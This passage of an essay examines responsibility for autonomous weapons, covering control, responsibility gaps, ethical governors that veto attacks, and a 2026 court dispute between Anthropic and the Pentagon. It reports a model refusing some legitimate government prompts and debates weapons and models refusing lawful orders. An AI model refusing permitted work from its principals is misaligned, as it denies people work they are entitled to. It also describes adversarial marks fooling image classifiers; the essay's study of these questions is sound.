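3. Without that order, the outcome would not happen in any relevantly similar situation.

The outcome then tracks the order, as a thermometer reading tracks the temperature. The phrase about similar situations excludes luck. A gunner who fires blindly over a hill and happens to hit an ammunition truck did not control that hit, because a slightly different shot would have missed. Himmelreich claims only that the three conditions are sufficient for control, not that they are necessary, and he does not specify which situations count as relevantly similar.

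In one of Himmelreich's cases, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a specific enemy compound at a specific time, and it does. If the weapon is reliable, the same order would lead to the same bombing in every similar situation, and without the order nobody would bomb the compound. The commander therefore controls whether the bombing happens. Himmelreich uses the case to show that commanders do not lose control merely because a weapon can act alone. But a person chose this target, so the weapon is working as a guided one, and a cruise missile could have carried out the same order.

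In his other, harder case, the commander orders the weapon to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets, and it then flies without contact. It finds a target that it must attack at once or lose, correctly classifies it as legitimate, and attacks. Even so, the commander did not control whether the weapon attacked this target, because in similar situations the same order would have led it to attack a different target or none.

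Himmelreich distinguishes a particular outcome, in which the weapon flies and attacks this target, from a more general, probabilistic outcome, in which it flies and attacks some target or none. He concludes that the commander controls the probabilistic outcome, because it happens whenever the commander gives the order and never without it. He concedes to Sparrow that the particular attack does not track the order, but denies that the commander therefore lacks any control that matters.

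Commanders usually care about an outcome between these two, such as destroying at least one tank. Himmelreich mentions that a similar definition could use probabilities, and in a rough version these depend heavily on how one describes the outcome. The munition that was 95 per cent sure to attack one of five tanks had only a 19 per cent chance of attacking any particular one. Launching ten that choose independently raises the chance that a particular tank is attacked to about 88 per cent, which is good even for a guided weapon. But it also creates a 40 per cent chance that at least one munition attacks something other than a tank.

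No real weapon meets the strict definition. For example, a bomb on its way to the compound may lose its satellite signal and miss. Himmelreich excludes such situations by assuming that the weapon in his first case functions reliably. The more of these situations we exclude, the more control commanders count as having, whichever kind of weapon they use.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The family of someone the weapon killed may object that the commander is responsible for that death, not for an abstract outcome. Himmelreich states the problem as three claims, at least one of which must be false:

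1. The commander does not have control over this particular attack.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for this particular attack.

Rejecting any one of them is one way to avoid a responsibility gap. A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody is responsible, even though a person who had done the same thing would be. Philosophers have rejected each of them, for the reasons in the table.

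| Claim rejected | Reason | What the commander is responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| The commander does not control this attack | A weaker kind of control is enough | This attack |
| Responsibility requires control | People can be responsible for how things turn out, even by luck | This attack |
| Responsibility requires control | What matters is whether the outcome reflects a person's judgements and attitudes | This attack, so far as it reflects them |
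| Responsibility requires control | It is enough to trace the outcome back to an earlier act that the person did control | This attack, by way of the order |
| The commander is responsible for this attack | Control over a risk makes a person responsible for taking it | The risk |

The last row is Himmelreich's own answer. Its advantage is that it grants his opponents the most, including a demanding definition of control and the principle that responsibility requires control. But it denies something most people would say without hesitation. He tries to make this denial easier to accept by separating two parts of the intuition. He argues that the commander clearly must answer for something, but that it is much less clear exactly what.

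Tracing is closer to ordinary thinking. A drunk driver who couldn't brake in time is still responsible for the crash because he earlier chose to drink and drive. Someone might object that tracing makes a commander only indirectly responsible. Himmelreich replies that all responsibility is indirect on a tracing theory, so the objection would have little to do with weapons.

### The random killing and the failed rescue

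Himmelreich supports his answer with an example he calls Random Killing. A killer has two victims at his mercy and a machine that kills exactly one of them at random. He starts it, and the first victim dies. He controlled whether one of the two would die, but not which one. Nobody would excuse him because he couldn't choose the victim, so it seems control over a probabilistic outcome can be enough for responsibility.

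He admits that the killer, unlike most commanders, has bad intentions. The killer's machine also always murders someone, whereas a patrol might attack only legitimate targets or find nothing at all. A closer comparison would be a machine that treats a thousand patients at a time and, on one run in a hundred, kills one of them. Anyone who starts it should be able to defend doing so, but whether they deserve blame for a death depends on how ill the patients were and whether a safer treatment was available.

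In Himmelreich's Failed Rescue example, the commander of a mountain rescue team has good intentions and sends rangers to save an injured climber who will die without help. Everyone knows the rescue is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. The commander wanted the opposite, yet it is reasonable to ask the commander to explain the decision. Himmelreich says that whether the commander is also to blame depends on the evidence available at the time and the duties of the job, among other things.

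The example shows that a commander can be answerable for a mission that goes wrong, but it is less useful for deciding whether the risk was fair, because the rangers knew about the danger and the climber stood to gain from the attempt. A family driving through a valley where an autonomous weapon is searching for tanks may neither know about the risk nor have anything to gain from it.

### Is control over a risk more than control over the launch?

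Himmelreich describes the probabilistic outcome as a risk of harm, but his wording does not specify the size of any risk. A weapon in flight must attack either some target or none, so saying that it flies and does one or the other adds nothing to saying that it flies. Control over that outcome is therefore just control over the launch, and Sparrow never denied that commanders have that.

A small change repairs this, which is to include the chances in the outcome. For example, the outcome could be that the weapon flies over a valley where it will make four wrong attacks on average. A commander can often reduce that number, for instance by launching at night, when there is less traffic. A commander who chooses the place, the hour and the weapon's threshold for attacking has much more control than one who can only say yes or no, even though neither can choose which vehicle the weapon attacks.

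The repaired version also allows for degrees of control, which the original does not. An officer who receives one weapon with fixed settings and an assigned search area controls only the launch. A superior who set the area and the threshold controls more of the risk and should bear more responsibility.

Himmelreich limits his claim in a note to commanders who have a real choice between launching, which risks harm, and not launching, which does not. Taken literally, that leaves out many wartime decisions. For an officer defending a town from a tank column, both launching the weapon and holding it back put people in danger. The officer is still accountable for the choice, but the relevant question is which risk was worse.

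Wood (2024), in a reply to the philosopher Isaac Taylor, puts more emphasis on the launch. He argues that in almost all cases some person or people are "ultimately and obviously responsible" for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. Holding them responsible for everything that follows seems too strong. If a manufacturer hid a fault in the software, the resulting deaths would still follow from the commander's decision, but the manufacturer would be far more responsible for them. Wood is right, though, that somebody has almost always decided to send an autonomous weapon into battle.

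### What must the commander know?

In his closing pages, Himmelreich considers the objection that, even if we drop the argument about control, the commander could not have known what the weapon would do. He answers that neither people nor machines are perfect at telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, so anyone can foresee that an autonomous weapon might make mistakes. He thinks it plausible that people have a duty to know more when more is at stake, and when their job is to make decisions that affect others. He also expects armed forces to test the weapons and tell commanders how often they malfunction.

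Himmelreich extends the argument to weapons that go wrong in a different way. The weapon in his main example falsely believes that surrendering soldiers are legitimate targets. Another weapon might intend to kill people it knows are illegitimate targets. Himmelreich thinks that a commander who launches a weapon takes both risks, and that a general awareness that things can go wrong covers both. He describes these points as suggestive, not conclusive.

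Every weapon can hit the wrong target, so knowing that this one might does not help a commander decide whether to use it. The commander needs to know roughly how often it will. Suppose testers can say only that the weapon mistakes between 0.1 and 5 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a valley with 200 civilian vehicles, it would make between 0.2 and 10 wrong attacks on average. Many commanders would accept an average of 0.2 to stop a tank column, but few should accept 10.

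A commander who launches the weapon anyway is answerable for using it without knowing which figure was right. That may be defensible in an emergency, but saying that mistakes happen is not a good enough defence. If careless testers had assured the commander that the rate was 0.1 per cent, the commander should still explain the launch, but the testers deserve most of the blame. Controlling a risk that nobody can estimate is therefore enough to make a commander answerable for taking it, but not enough to make them blameworthy for how large it turned out to be.

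Himmelreich leaves open how improbable an event can be and still belong to the outcome that the commander controls. Suppose a drone's navigation fails, and it crosses a border and attacks a wedding 200 kilometres from its search area. If the outcome is defined only as the weapon flying and attacking something or nothing, it includes the attack on the wedding. It would be unfair to treat this attack like one on a tractor in the valley, unless someone had warned the commander about the navigation. Himmelreich also leaves for later work what changes when an organisation, rather than one officer, makes the decision.

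### Weapons that respond to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) require more of the weapon in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Diplomats and campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" for the control people should keep over force, but they don't agree on what it means. The paper sets out to define it and proposes two necessary conditions.

Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Their tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold that person responsible for those effects.

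The idea of tracking in both definitions comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, but its meaning differs. Himmelreich requires the outcome to track whether the commander gives an order, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system's behaviour to track people's reasons. Suppose the drone with the 30-minute order attacks the vehicle whose crew has climbed out with raised hands, although the commander now has a reason to spare it. Under Himmelreich's definition, the commander has exactly as much control as before, because the drone is flying on that commander's order. Under the other definition, the drone was not under meaningful human control, because it failed to respond to a reason that matters.

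That seems the better description of what has gone wrong, and it also explains why a good test score may be misleading. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf pictures in its training data had snow in them, and it had learned to detect the snow. It gave the right answers until someone gave it a picture of a husky in snow. A weapon with a similar flaw could attack the right vehicles throughout its trials without responding to anything that makes a vehicle a legitimate target.

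The tracing condition addresses a problem that Himmelreich largely leaves to future testing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who understand a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders will allow for them. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training with it. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so a responsibility gap remains. Himmelreich could answer that the commanders still chose to take a risk, but they made that choice without the programmers' knowledge of what the risk was.

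Meeting the tracing condition may be difficult in practice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can follow the laws of war in that place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that a formal duty to consider all this ensures that commanders can do it.

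A strict reading of the tracking condition would also rule out many guided weapons. A satellite-guided bomb does not respond if a bus stops at its target coordinates after the crew releases it. One could fairly reply that the bomb is only part of the system, and that the crew responded to reasons until shortly before it fell. But this reply makes the condition depend on how long a weapon goes without human attention and how much can change in that time. An autonomous weapon that searches for two minutes might then be under better control than a cruise missile that flies for two hours.

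A commander can also help to meet the condition by choosing where to use the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control on roads closed to cyclists. By the same reasoning, a weapon that cannot recognise civilians might be under control in a stretch of sea, provided the commander is right that there are no civilians there.

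A weapon can be under meaningful control in this sense and still be used wrongly. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot follow the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack, the weapon responds to that commander's bad reasons, and the attack is easy to trace to someone who understood it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that such a case meets both conditions for meaningful control, and the commander clearly deserves punishment.

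### A tolerated failure rate

Simpson and Müller care less about how much the commander controls than about how often the weapon may fail and who bears the risk. They use "tolerance level" to mean how reliable a machine ought to be. One of their examples is the malaria drug mefloquine. Suppose it should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. A single patient with hallucinations does not show whether the drug meets this standard, because that depends on what happens to many other patients. If the drug meets the standard, the company that sells it may owe the patient compensation, but nobody is to blame.

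They apply the same reasoning to weapons. Public authorities should set the tolerance level and enforce it, engineers should build weapons that meet it, and commanders should use them only within the stated limits. Anyone who fails in any of these duties is to blame for the unjust deaths that result. The tolerance level could still allow a weapon to attack, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants.

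The tolerance level must be strict enough that the weapon exposes civilians on the other side to less risk than an all-human force would, and that this risk is as low as is technologically feasible. Simpson and Müller consider how risk is distributed as well as how many people die. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which reduces expected deaths to 20. Another reduces them to 11 by almost eliminating the risk for 19 million people and making it five times as high for the other million. Simpson and Müller regard the second policy as morally objectionable because it endangers some people for the benefit of others.

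They think a good autonomous weapon avoids this objection because it leaves nobody worse off. It takes the soldiers it replaces out of danger and makes the other side's civilians safer, though the soldiers gain more.

That may be true on average but false for particular people. Suppose a weapon halves civilian deaths but always mistakes one model of combine harvester for a tank. Farmers who own that model would be in more danger from the weapon than they were from soldiers, and the weapon would resemble the policy Simpson and Müller reject. A single failure rate for the whole population would hide this. Their own principle seems to require separate tests for the groups the software might treat differently.

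The comparison with human forces can also mislead in another way. A platoon is the right comparison if the commander would otherwise have sent one into the valley. But if the valley was too dangerous for a platoon, the alternative may have been no attack at all. In that case the weapon adds to the risk for civilians there, however well it compares with soldiers elsewhere.

It can also take a long time to find out whether a weapon meets its tolerance level. Suppose the standard allows one wrong attack in 100. A weapon that makes wrong attacks at exactly that rate would still make three or more in about 8 per cent of series of 100 attacks. Three wrong attacks would therefore be a good reason to investigate, but not proof that the weapon was unfit. In the meantime, the families of the dead could not learn whether anyone was to blame for building it badly.

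In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) also argue that the important question is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. In their later paper, they add that the acceptable level may be lower for machines than for people, because we forgive some flaws as part of being human. If so, a weapon slightly safer than soldiers might still not be safe enough. Simpson and Müller would partly agree, since they require the risk to be as low as technology allows, but they would accept the weapon if nobody could build a safer one.

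They also say that the people who make the machine's use possible, including designers, manufacturers and regulators, have a duty to keep the risk acceptable. On this view, much of what a commander seems to control after launch depends on work that others did years earlier.

### Measuring a person's share

None of these accounts measures how much a person contributes to an outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to do so with information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication. Their main example is a weapon that classifies each object it detects as a target or as "noise", meaning something that resembles a target but that nobody should attack. An operator sees the classification, combines it with independent information, and decides whether to attack. The operator's share of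 responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Y is the machine's classification of the object, and Z is whether an attack takes place. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits. For possible results with probabilities p, H = −Σ p log₂ p, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain result has an entropy of 0. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the attack that remains once the machine's classification is known. In the model, only the operator can account for this remaining uncertainty.

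For example, suppose the machine classifies half of all objects as targets, and the operator follows its classification 90 per cent of the time, whether or not it classifies the object as a target. The weapon then attacks half of all objects, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Given the classification, the chances of the two results are 90 and 10 per cent, so the remaining entropy is about 0.47 bits. The operator's share is therefore about 47 per cent. If the operator follows the machine 99 per cent of the time, the share falls to about 8 per cent.

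Douer and Meyer then calculate the share for a perfectly rational operator. It drops below 20 per cent if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, where sensitivity is a standard measure of how well each can tell targets from noise. It is close to zero if the machine is more than three times as sensitive. These figures assume that the operator and the machine's designers roughly agree on how serious different mistakes are. An operator who strongly disagrees with the designers about this has good reason to overrule even a better machine, and so has a larger share.

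They conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because the human may have almost no effect on the result. In their model, it makes no difference whether the operator must approve each attack or merely can stop it, partly because the model ignores time. A crew with a few seconds to stop an attack is in a worse position than one whose weapon waits for permission.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor signals that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts an automatic wash. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors wrongly signals that a full tank is empty, and the wash ruins the milk. Still, 99.975 per cent of the alerts are correct, whereas operators estimated that they could judge a tank's state correctly 90 per cent of the time.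 Even an operator who suspects a false alert does better on average by starting the wash, because an unnecessary inspection costs 750 shekels and ruined milk is rare. The best policy is therefore always to obey the alert, so the operator's calculated share of responsibility is zero.

Five people at the factory disagreed about an incident the researchers described, in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker blamed the operator who had obeyed the alert. A control-room operator thought that person had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. Five people are too few to prove much, but their answers suggest that weapons investigations could blame a crew for trusting a usually reliable computer, even when the crew had little chance of detecting its error.

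The formula gives odd results as a measure of moral responsibility. It assigns 100 per cent to an operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin, and zero to one who carefully checks every classification and always agrees, even though the second operator could have stopped every attack. Douer and Meyer avoid the first result by assuming a rational operator, and they say the formula measures causal contribution, which is only part of what people mean by responsibility. The formula also averages over many decisions. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds three measures for investigating past events, though using them on real systems requires assuming that the system's statistical behaviour stays the same over time.

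The model mostly leaves out the commander's contribution. It treats the proportion of real targets among the objects as fixed, although the commander may have determined it by choosing where and when to send the weapon. If nobody intervenes after launch, the machine's classification determines every attack, and the formula gives a human share of zero whether the commander sent the weapon over an empty sea or a market town.

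## Should a weapon be able to refuse an order?

A commander who has lost contact with a drone cannot tell it to spare a crew that has just surrendered. Some researchers would therefore give weapons a veto, meaning software that can stop an attack a person has ordered. The software would apply conditions that somebody set beforehand, much as a lift is built not to move with its doors open, and the commander who gives the order may have had no part in setting them.

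### Two designs

Ronald Arkin, who thinks robots could behave better in war than soldiers do, built a prototype of such software with two colleagues in 2009, using US Army funding. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the program that proposes attacks and the controls that carry them out, and it works in four steps:

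1. It turns data from sensors and mission plans into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It compares these statements with coded prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If the attack would violate even one, the governor blocks it.
3. It looks for a rule that requires the attack, such as an instruction to engage enemy convoys. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
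4. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination whose expected damage is acceptable given the target's military importance. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

Arkin's team tested the governor only in simulation, on an imaginary aircraft with made-up figures for its weapons' effects. In one trial, the aircraft detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside the area where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the rules protected cemeteries as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

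These trials show that the rules work when the aircraft correctly identifies what is in view. They do not test whether it can do so, because the team assumed that accurate recognition was possible. Arkin told the science writer Hyman that he had handed in the project and got little or no feedback, so he did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use it.

In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The philosopher Don Howard makes the bolder claim, in Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, that a drone built on Arkin's model would not have fired at the hospital unless a person overrode it. He assumes that the drone would have had the hospital's coordinates or recognised a red cross on it. But the American military's investigation found that the gunship's crew had taken off without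 the list of protected sites, and the general who presented the findings said the building had no red cross or red crescent that the crew could readily see at night. A governor with the same information might well have allowed the attack. A simple lock that kept the guns from firing until somebody had loaded the list would have been more useful.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose a narrower veto. People would choose the target, as they do for any guided weapon. The weapon would then look for unexpected signs of protection near the target, such as a Red Cross emblem, a signal of surrender or a religious site, and abandon the attack if it detected one. It would not assess whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive, which they think would be much harder to do in software. Their design is a conceptual model, and they do not report that anyone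 has built or tested it.

Supporters of weapons that can refuse orders hope they would prevent accidents like the one at Grdelica, in Serbia, in April 1999, when a NATO guided bomb hit a railway bridge as a passenger train crossed, killing at least ten people. According to NATO's commander, the airman guiding the bomb had less than a second to react after the train came into view. Software might react faster, but it cannot stop a bomb in mid-air. It would have to steer the bomb to a harmless place within reach, or disarm the fuze if that was still possible.

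### Whose order does the weapon follow?

If orders fully determined what a weapon did, it would carry out unlawful orders as readily as lawful ones. To refuse an unlawful order, it must be able to disobey its commander. The ability that provides this moral benefit also loosens the link between orders and actions, so a weapon cannot both reject bad orders and have its actions fully determined by its orders.

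In Arkin's design, a weapon that refuses an order is carrying out an earlier instruction. The governor stores the laws of war separately from the rules for a particular mission, and changing them requires the permission of two people. If it blocks an attack on a hospital, it is following rules that people wrote and approved. Many torpedoes similarly shut down if they turn back towards the submarine that fired them, and nobody thinks they are acting on their own values. The veto gives the officer who ordered the attack less control over the weapon, which seems to support Sparrow's argument, but it may give more control to the officer's superiors, who had also ordered everyone not to attack hospitals.

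That answer works less well for a veto that software learns from examples. Howard and others want to supplement Arkin's rules with neural networks that acquire moral habits through training, roughly as children do. Arkin objects that an operator could not reliably predict what such a machine would do, and that it could not reconstruct the reasons for its choices. Howard replies that people are also somewhat unpredictable and often make up justifications afterwards. That is true, but it does little to help a commander plan an attack. It would also be hard to say whose instruction the weapon was following if it refused on grounds that nobody had written down.

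### Stopping an attack and starting one

Himmelreich's standard, robust tracking control, requires an outcome to occur if the commander gives the order and not otherwise. A weapon that is allowed only to abort attacks fails the first condition, because an order no longer guarantees a strike, but it meets the second, because it never strikes without an order. A weapon that may also pick new targets fails both.

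| Weapon | Will it attack the target it was sent to attack? | May it attack something else by design? |
|---|---|---|
| Guided weapon without a veto | Yes, unless something goes wrong | No |
| Guided weapon that may abort | Not if it detects a reason to stop | No |
| Weapon that may abort and pick a new target | Not if it detects a reason to stop | Yes |

Suppose a commander fires a missile at a rocket launcher that is shelling a town, and the missile's software can veto the strike. The missile's camera detects a red cross on an ambulance beside the launcher, so the software steers the missile into an empty field and the ambulance crew survives. Now suppose there is no ambulance, and the software mistakes two red straps on a white tarpaulin for the emblem. A second missile takes 15 minutes to arrive, and by then the launcher has killed eight people in the town. The enemy killed them, but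 a missile without a veto would probably have saved them. The people who set the veto's threshold should have to explain that choice to the victims' families.

The share of a veto's refusals that are mistaken depends partly on how often people order strikes they shouldn't. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 strikes ordered would hit a protected site by mistake, and that the veto stops 9 of these. If it also stops 2 per cent of the 990 legitimate strikes, or about 20, then roughly two in three refusals are mistaken. The veto would still save lives overall if a mistaken refusal led, on average, to less than about 45 per cent as many deaths as a strike on a protected site. That is likely when the weapon refuses to attack an empty depot, and much less likely when it is a missile defending a crowded city. The gain also shrinks if targeting staff check less carefully because they expect the weapon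 to catch their errors.

If the missile is allowed to find another target after abandoning the first, it could turn away from the tarpaulin, search the next valley, mistake a lorry loaded with pipes for a launcher, and kill the driver. The launcher it was sent to destroy would still be firing, and the commander's order would have led to an attack that nobody specified.

Arkin's governor can only allow, block or modify an attack that another program proposes, but that program may choose targets itself. In the simulations, the program proposed attacking every enemy it identified. A drone with the governor could therefore weaken the link between orders and actions in two ways, by blocking an attack that someone ordered or by making one that nobody ordered. Galliott and Scholz avoid the second by having people supply the target.

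### Fake red crosses

An enemy who knows about the veto can exploit it by painting red crosses on legitimate targets. If the enemy in the example does this to half of them, and the veto detects nine in ten of the crosses, the veto stops about 455 legitimate strikes instead of about 20. It still prevents only 9 strikes on protected sites.

Galliott and Scholz point out that such deception is unlawful and call it perfidy under Article 37 of the First Additional Protocol. Strictly, that article covers feigning protection in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy, while Article 38 bans misuse of the emblem more generally. They suggest that staff could check suspicious emblems with the Red Cross, and that the weapon should respond only to protected objects the targeting staff did not expect. If the staff already knew about a red cross and had judged it fake, the weapon would carry out the attack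 and keep a record for later review.

This largely deals with fakes that somebody has spotted, but it leaves the veto as a safeguard against mistakes that offers little protection against crimes. A commander who wants to destroy a real hospital could tell the weapon to expect a red cross there. The record might help to convict the commander, but only after the patients had been killed.

*A next generation protective emblem* (2024) suggests marking protected people and places with a machine-readable signal, and considers encryption and authentication to prevent misuse. Such a signal would be harder to fake than paint, but the jamming that cuts a drone's radio link might block it too.

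The opposite trick is to hide a genuine emblem from the software. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which marks resembling wear and tear made an image classifier mistake every stop sign for a speed limit sign. Another team tried the altered signs on software that must first find a sign in the whole scene, and it recognised all of them. Galliott and Scholz admit that this needs more research. If the trick worked on a weapon that is allowed only to abort an attack, the weapon would attack the target a person had chosen, as an ordinary guided weapon would.

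### Tyrants and obedient machines

A ruler who wants to turn an army on the public needs thousands of soldiers to obey, and some of them may not. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused coup leaders' orders to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup then collapsed. Refusal does not always work. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, China's leaders replaced him and sent the army in anyway, but they still had to find officers and soldiers who would go. A ruler with enough obedient machines would need far fewer willing people, which is a serious reason to want machines that can refuse.

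However, a ruler who controls the weapons may also control their software. Howard notes that other armed forces could design their robots to fire by default where Arkin's would hold fire. A coded veto may restrain a rogue colonel who has no access to the code, but it will not restrain a government that can order engineers to delete it. The veto would survive such a government only if somebody outside the government controlled it.

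Militaries usually reply that a weapon must obey lawful commands. Troops under attack need their missiles to fire, and their commander cannot plan around unpredictable refusals. In a democracy there is also an objection of principle, because voters can remove a government that misuses force but cannot remove the engineers who programmed a weapon to refuse orders. A rule against firing on armed crowds in the capital might stop a dictator, but it might also stop an elected government from defending parliament against a coup.

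### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, American courts took up a related dispute over a supplier's limits on lawful military orders. It concerned Claude, a general-purpose AI model, rather than a weapon that had refused an order. Claude's maker, Anthropic, had supplied it for military use on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded a contract allowing all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused in February, the government labelled the company a supply chain risk and moved to exclude its products from defence work.

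*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes both sides at length. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but argued that some uses were beyond what current technology could "safely and reliably do". In an essay that January, he had called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", which is closer to the argument about tyrants.

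Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, objected to terms that would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". He also wrote that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly complained that a supplier of essential AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

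Hegseth's word "veto" obscures the difference between a contract that forbids a use and a model that refuses it. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms, and the California court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. It also could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. An officer who ignored the limits would have broken the contract, but the contract could not have made the software refuse. Refusals built into a model are closer to Arkin's governor. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

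The federal appeals court in Washington gave more weight to what Anthropic might build into later versions of Claude. On September 25 the majority ruled that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that its good intentions made no difference under the statute. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic's lawyer had told the court that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could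 choose not to buy it (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

The Pentagon's objection is stronger against hidden refusals than against these contract terms. A commander can plan around two forbidden uses that are written down, but may discover a refusal the model learned in training only when the software declines a task. The objection also doesn't rule out a governor like Arkin's. The armed forces would approve its rules themselves, and it is meant to block only attacks that the law or their rules of engagement forbid. Anthropic's terms, by contrast, came from a supplier and excluded some uses that might have been lawful. The immediate stakes were smaller than the language of the dispute suggests. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that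 the argument was about a possible future request and that the Pentagon was not trying to put language models into autonomous weapons.

The courts have reached different results under different laws. On August 27, the California court set aside one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, but the appeals court's 2–1 decision left another in force, so the Pentagon may still exclude Claude from its systems. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

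## What changes when the subordinate is a machine and not a soldier?

Armies have always depended on subordinates who can refuse an order, misunderstand it, or carry it out in an unexpected way. If the objection to autonomous weapons is that orders influence their actions without determining them, someone could reply that the same is true of any platoon. An officer who sends thirty soldiers into a village does not determine which door they open first or whom they shoot, yet few people think this makes it wrong to send soldiers.

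### Why commanders leave soldiers room to decide

Many armies deliberately loosen the link between orders and actions. Under mission command, which grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian practice and which NATO armies now teach, a superior states the aim of an operation and leaves most of the method to subordinates. Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge to stop enemy tanks crossing the river that night, but the lieutenant finds the enemy building a floating bridge a mile upstream. Staying where he is would follow the order literally but could let the tanks cross, so he should move upstream. The captain stated the purpose so that the lieutenant could work this out without asking.

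The captain can give his subordinate this freedom because the subordinate understands why the bridge mattered. Schieman, who teaches at West Point, points out that this understanding matters a great deal when communications fail, because commanders expect soldiers who have lost contact to infer a reasonable course from the mission, the result the commander wanted and the risks he would accept. Schieman thinks it would be altogether inappropriate to trust Captor, the American torpedo mine, in that way. Captor could identify something that made a particular noise and destroy it, so its commanders only had to know how reliably it did so and where to put it.

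The drone searching a valley for armoured vehicles is more like Captor than the lieutenant. If the two sides agreed a ceasefire after the drone lost its radio link, it would keep attacking, whereas a lieutenant who saw enemy crews sitting on their tanks and waving would at least wonder what had happened.

The captain can also question the lieutenant. American officers have subordinates explain the plan back to them before setting out, so that misunderstandings can be corrected in time. Afterwards, they can ask a subordinate what he saw and why he fired. Recognition software in a munition gives a score without explaining it. A language model on board could restate the aim in English and offer reasons later, but the commander would still need evidence that those reasons explained what the weapon did.

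Finally, the lieutenant is accountable for what he does. If he shoots prisoners, a court martial can convict him, and the fear of that, along with his conscience, may restrain him when nobody is watching. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, adds that soldiers who break the laws of war nearly always understand what the law requires. He counts this understanding as a moral achievement even when they misuse it. It also explains why people blame the soldier as well as the officer who sent him.

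Soldiers do not always fit this description. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020) reports an experiment in which cadets and civilians either chose an action freely or followed an experimenter's order, then estimated the time between the action and its result. The interval tends to seem shorter to people who feel that they caused the result. Civilians gave longer estimates under orders than when they chose freely, whereas junior cadets gave long estimates in both conditions. Some military subordinates may therefore feel less agency than mission command assumes. But a cadet who feels that way is still responsible if he commits murder, and a superior can train, reassign or prosecute him.

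### Who takes the soldier's share?

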